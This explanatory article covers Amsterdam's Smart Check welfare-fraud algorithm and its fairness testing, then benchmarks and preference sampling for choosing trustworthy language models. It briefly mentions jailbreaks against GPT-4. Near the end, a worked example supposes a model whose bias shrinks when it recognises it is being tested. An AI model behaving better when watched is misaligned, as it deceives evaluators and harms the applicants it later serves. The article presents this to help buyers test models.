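The staff who judged the flags may have affected the result too. The pilot's bias was against women and Dutch applicants, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often before. In both cases city employees decided which flags were mistakes. If they were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, those groups would appear to have more wrong flags whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them. However, experts also judged the first model's flags, and those showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

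To separate these causes, the city could have run both versions of the model on the same pilot applications. It could then have asked staff to judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the score or the applicant's nationality.

The journalists' data cannot settle the matter because they received only group totals calculated by the city and could not check individual records. They saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers. But when the city reran its analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, although they led to the same conclusions.

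### How certain did the city have to be?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council the pilot was over. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. In April 2024 the council agreed to end the project.

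Groot Wassink had told the council in a letter that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. She is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved the project, but her objection is sound. The city had chosen a fairness metric with care but apparently set no allowable range for it, and no pilot, however large, could meet a requirement to show with certainty that the gap is zero.

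A numerical limit would have made a longer pilot more useful. Suppose the city had decided in advance to accept a gap between men and women of up to 5 points. The interval in the earlier example, −0.8 to 5.8 points, extends slightly beyond that limit, so the pilot would have been inconclusive. Another year at the same pace would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications and cut the margin of error about in half. If the measured gap had stayed at 2.5 points, the whole interval would then have been within the limit. But a longer pilot would also have exposed thousands more people to a model the city already had reason to distrust.

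In October 2023 Amsterdam's audit office advised the city executive to decide for itself whether algorithms are fair, and to discuss with the council how certain it should be that they are free of bias. The executive accepted the advice in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) and planned to hold the discussion in the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

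### Objections that a smaller gap would not answer

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling every applicant to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but continued with the model. Its data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

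De Koning thought that the Participation Council was too afraid of another scandal ever to support Smart Check. That fear had a basis, since the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm. The council also objected that profiling everyone was disproportionate, and better performance, such as a smaller gap, would not answer that objection.

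Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a more technical criticism of the reweighing. He pointed out that a model can treat each group equally on average while discriminating against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose that the four groups below are the same size:

| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Non-Dutch | 10% | 20% | 15% |
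| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Separate tests by sex and by nationality would find no gap, even though non-Dutch women are twice as likely as Dutch women to be wrongly flagged. The city could test combinations of characteristics, but each split leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less certain. The journalists could not test for this problem because they only had totals for one characteristic at a time.

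In November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop using the model. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. For such an algorithm, the city would need to compare recall between groups, as in the studies of public services with limited places.

The city told the council about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work, and council member Elisabeth IJmker objected to the delay. She said that questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified are political, and that officials cannot settle them with a checklist. She also asked what else the money could have paid for. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

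### Back to the caseworkers

Ending the project meant keeping the caseworkers' process, which the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, but did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

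One argument for holding a model to a higher standard is that its mistakes may be harder to challenge. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Smart Check's design should have made its scores easy to explain, but Çapkurt could not find out whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them.

Amsterdam has described its precautions against bias among caseworkers but has published less about whether they work. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city says that a second employee checks every decision, that staff can take training on prejudice, and that it does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. It counted 301 complaints in three years about how employees had treated people, but did not sort them by type. None of this would show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more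 often than men. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Such a report could follow *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency. The researchers used five years of real decisions to examine disparities at each stage of recruitment and over time, because there was little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves within the organisations that use it. Amsterdam could examine its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, using the measure it chose for Smart Check.

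## Language models scored on many trust dimensions

Amsterdam could test Smart Check on its own past applications. But an organisation that wants a language model usually buys access to one that another company trained, and starts by comparing candidates on published test results. It cannot retrain them with a fairness correction, and the published scores come from tasks that may be very different from its own. Suppose the invented lender now wants a language model to answer applicants' questions and draft letters to them.

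### Benchmarks from 2022 to 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most early benchmarks for language models focused on accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, applied several metrics to the same tasks and tested 30 models on them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

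*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight trust dimensions: toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics (moral judgement) and fairness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was easier to mislead with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), possibly because it follows instructions more precisely. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), TrustLLM (2024) set out principles for eight dimensions and measured six of them on 16 models, using more than 30 datasets.

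*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) examined language models on the same six dimensions as TrustLLM. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of workshops on trustworthy language models, describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times.

Buyers can turn to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models as they come out. Its main index combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Neither these nor the firm's additional evaluations compare how a model treats different groups of people. The closest is a test of how well models answer in 16 languages. A lender that wants a fairness score for a current model may therefore have to run its own test.

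### Testing fairness when the output is text

A loan decision fits into a confusion matrix, but a letter does not, so testers have to turn text into something they can count.

The most direct way is to count how often the model succeeds for each group. The lender could collect 500 real questions from each of two groups of applicants and have loan officers mark the model's replies. If 92% of replies to group 1 and 88% of replies to group 2 are correct, the gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 7.7.

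The lender can also send pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that suggests a group, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. It might request the same refusal letter for two applicants with different names and ask graders which letter is colder. A language model often words its reply differently even when the prompt is the same, so the lender also needs pairs of identical prompts for comparison. If graders see a clear difference in tone in 12% of the pairs with different names and 11% of the identical pairs, the names probably had little effect. The lender should also record which name got the colder letter, since random variation would favour each about equally.

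Stereotype tests use questions that can't be answered from the text. For example, a question might be which of two customers missed a payment, when the passage doesn't include that information. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the score depends on how often the model picks the person from the stereotyped group.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. One that refuses every question mentioning race would pass the stereotype test, but it couldn't help an applicant who wants to complain about racial discrimination. Testers can also ask the model for yes-or-no decisions and calculate the usual fairness metrics, but they would learn little about how it writes.

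### Similar ability, very different error rates

Artificial Analysis also tests how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Their test reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18/30, or 60%.

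In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort and Argon at high, its highest setting. The firm asks each of 3,000 questions once and gives the models no tools, so they must answer from memory. For reasoning models, it sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. A chatbot that can search the lender's documents might make far fewer mistakes.

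Argon is also less capable than Astra. In September it only tied Astra's predecessor on the main index, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported, and Astra has since gained five points. Gemini 4 Carbon is a better comparison because it scores just below Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's rate as 11% at high effort. The rate is 4% at medium effort, so a buyer should treat each effort setting as a separate candidate.

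This difference has little effect on the main index, because the hallucination rate counts for only 5% of the score. Cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would add 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points to a score of around 60.

The hallucination rate can also mislead a buyer who looks at nothing else. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2, which now leads the test overall, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to Astra's. For a lender worried about how many applicants will be misinformed, the 12% is the more useful figure.

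### Why the frontier removes so few models

When models are scored on many dimensions, one model rarely beats another on all of them. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated, a given model would beat another on both of two dimensions one time in 4, but on all eight of DecodingTrust's dimensions only one time in 256.

In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, a MITRE Corporation study, Steinle (2025) found that 7 of 8 models in the DecodingTrust results were on the frontier. When Steinle averaged the TrustLLM results within each dimension, 11 of 21 models were on the frontier. RedPajama, an open model, was on the DecodingTrust frontier because it led Llama 2 by three points on one kind of robustness, although Llama 2 beat it on six dimensions and tied it on fairness. The frontier is more useful when there are many candidates and few dimensions. In a simulation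 of 1,000 random models with three scores each, only 30 were on the frontier.

Averaging always produces a ranking, but it lets a high score offset a low one. Llama 2 had the highest average on DecodingTrust, 74.7 (the paper prints 71.5, which does not match its table), but its machine ethics score was only 40.6, compared with 86.4 for GPT-3.5. Weighting all dimensions equally also gives more weight to a topic that the benchmark splits into several dimensions. DecodingTrust divides robustness into three, so robustness makes up 37.5% of a plain average and fairness 12.5%. On TrustLLM, each makes up a sixth.

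### Drawing the weights at random

A buyer who has worked out their weights, for instance by comparing pairs of models, can apply them directly. Steinle's preference sampling is for buyers who are unsure of their weights. It draws thousands of sets of weights at random, finds the model with the highest weighted score for each set, and reports the share of draws that each model wins. Steinle compares this to a hiring panel whose members each recommend one candidate.

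The weights in each draw are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting, alpha, for each dimension. A dimension's average weight is its alpha divided by the sum of all the alphas. If the alphas are 1, 1 and 1, every combination of three weights is equally likely. If they are 1, 3 and 1, the second dimension gets 60% of the weight on average. Larger alphas keep the draws closer to the average weights, so they represent more confidence.

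Suppose the lender is considering three language models:

| Model | Truthfulness | Fairness | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70.0 |
| K | 60 | 90 | 50 | 66.7 |
| L | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 |

All three are on the frontier. Four draws might look like this:

| Weights (truthfulness, fairness, robustness) | J | K | L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 77 | 63 | 67.5 | J |
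| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 58 | 76 | 66 | K |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 67 | 69 | 66.5 | K |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 69 | 63 | 65.5 | J |

J beats K whenever the weight on fairness is below 0.375. The shares over all possible draws follow from that:

| Alphas | Meaning | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | No preference, low confidence | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| 10, 10, 10 | Roughly equal weights, more confidence | 70% | 30% | 0% |
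| 1, 3, 1 | Favours fairness | 15% | 85% | 0% |

As equal alphas grow, J's share approaches 100%, because nearly every draw then resembles a plain average.

### What Steinle found

| Preference | TrustLLM winner | DecodingTrust winner |
|---|---|---|
| None, low confidence | GPT-4, 44.8% | Llama 2, 56.3% |
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama 2, 87.7% | Llama 2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open Assistant, 74.0% | Llama 2, 94.1% |

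The choice between GPT-4 and Llama 2 therefore depended mainly on whether the buyer cared more about robustness or privacy. On TrustLLM, even raising the alpha for privacy from 1 to 2, which increased privacy's average weight from 17% to 29%, put Llama 2 ahead of GPT-4. With an alpha of 10, Llama 2 won 99.3% of draws.

Preference sampling always ranked a single model first, while the frontier never narrowed the choice to one. It also left most models with no wins. Even after 100 million draws, only 5 of the 11 frontier models on TrustLLM and 4 of the 7 on DecodingTrust had won. Steinle concludes that the others should not count as trustworthy, since only a very narrow set of preferences would favour them.

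Model L is a counterexample to Steinle's expectation that, with enough draws, every frontier model would eventually win. The point halfway between J and K has scores of 75, 65 and 65, which match or beat L's on every dimension. So whatever the weights, either J or K scores at least as well as L, and no number of draws would give L a win. A buyer might still prefer L, because it is the only one of the three without a serious weakness.

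Steinle objects to averaging mainly because it ignores what the buyer values. A weighted average would fix that, so the real advantage of sampling is that it shows how far the choice depends on uncertain weights. But sampling ignores the size of each win. With one set of weights that favoured robustness, GPT-4 scored 71.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 71.8, and sampling would count a result like that as a full win for GPT-4. Steinle acknowledges that this may penalise models that often come second.

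The effect was large on TrustLLM. Baidu's ERNIE had the second-highest average but won none of the final draws. Open Assistant ranked 17th of 21 on average and had the lowest scores for truthfulness and machine ethics, yet it won about 10% of the final draws. Steinle sampled twice, first within each dimension and then across dimensions, using each model's share of wins in the first stage as its score in the second. ERNIE averaged 73 on robustness but won no robustness draws, so its robustness score in the second stage was zero.

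The shares also depend on which other models are in the comparison. If the lender adds a model M that resembles J, with scores of 85, 40 and 85, J and M split the wins that previously went to J. With all three alphas at 1, the shares become 30% for J, 32% for M and 38% for K. K now comes first, although neither its scores nor the lender's preferences have changed.

### Setting minimum scores first

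A share of wins compares candidates only with one another. If every candidate gave applicants bad advice, one of them would still have the largest share, so the lender needs minimum scores as well.

The lender should apply its minimum scores before drawing weights. If it requires a fairness score of at least 60, J drops out. With alphas of 1, 1 and 1, L then wins 55% of draws and K wins 45%. If it requires at least 60 on every dimension, only L qualifies, and a lender that had first discarded the models with no wins would already have removed L.

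Some benchmarks require a model to meet a minimum standard on each task to score any points for it. Artificial Analysis runs an office automation test in which a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it completed. In another of its tests, on legal work, a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

The lender should set its limits on harm to applicants where it can, such as the number of letters per thousand that misstate someone's legal rights. If it sets them in benchmark points, it has to name the test version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its hallucination test, which lowered most models' net scores though the models had not changed. The lender also has to allow for sampling error. The gap of 4 points in correct replies does not clearly meet a limit of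 5, because its interval extends to 7.7.

### Whether the scores hold in actual use

A minimum fairness score protects applicants only if the benchmark predicts how the model will treat them. The two benchmarks Steinle used do not even agree with each other. Four models appear in both, though perhaps in slightly different versions:

| Model | TrustLLM fairness | DecodingTrust fairness |
|---|---|---|
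| GPT-4 | 51.4 | 63.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 48.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 100.0 |

The model that ranks first on one benchmark ranks last on the other. The benchmarks use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared, and four models are too few to measure how the two benchmarks are related. But a buyer who relied on either benchmark alone could easily have picked the wrong model for their purpose.

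Four of the eight models on DecodingTrust scored a perfect 100 on fairness, including RedPajama, which did poorly on most other dimensions. On a test that measures gaps between groups, a weak model can get a perfect score by giving everyone the same answer, so a buyer should look at the answers too.

Tests of the same property can also give very different numbers. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a 51% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own figure was 4.2% in early versions of its launch announcement and 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

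Developers may also train on a benchmark's published questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis checks for this by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

Keeping test questions private does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Suppose a model's replies are worse for one group by 2 percentage points when it recognises a test and by 8 points when it does not. If it recognises 90% of benchmark prompts as tests, its measured gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points. If it mistakes only 5% of real questions for a test, its gap in use is 7.7 points. With a limit of 5 points, the lender would accept this model and might prefer it to one with a constant gap of 4 points, even though the second model would treat applicants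 better.

The lender can reduce this risk by testing the remaining candidates on its own past questions, with names and other personal details replaced, in the same software that applicants will use. These prompts should look much more like real use than benchmark questions do. After launch, staff can grade a random sample of live replies from each group in the same way. If the gap between groups is much larger than in testing, the lender should stop relying on the earlier score, whether the cause is test recognition or a change in what applicants ask. It should also repeat the comparison whenever the seller updates the model.
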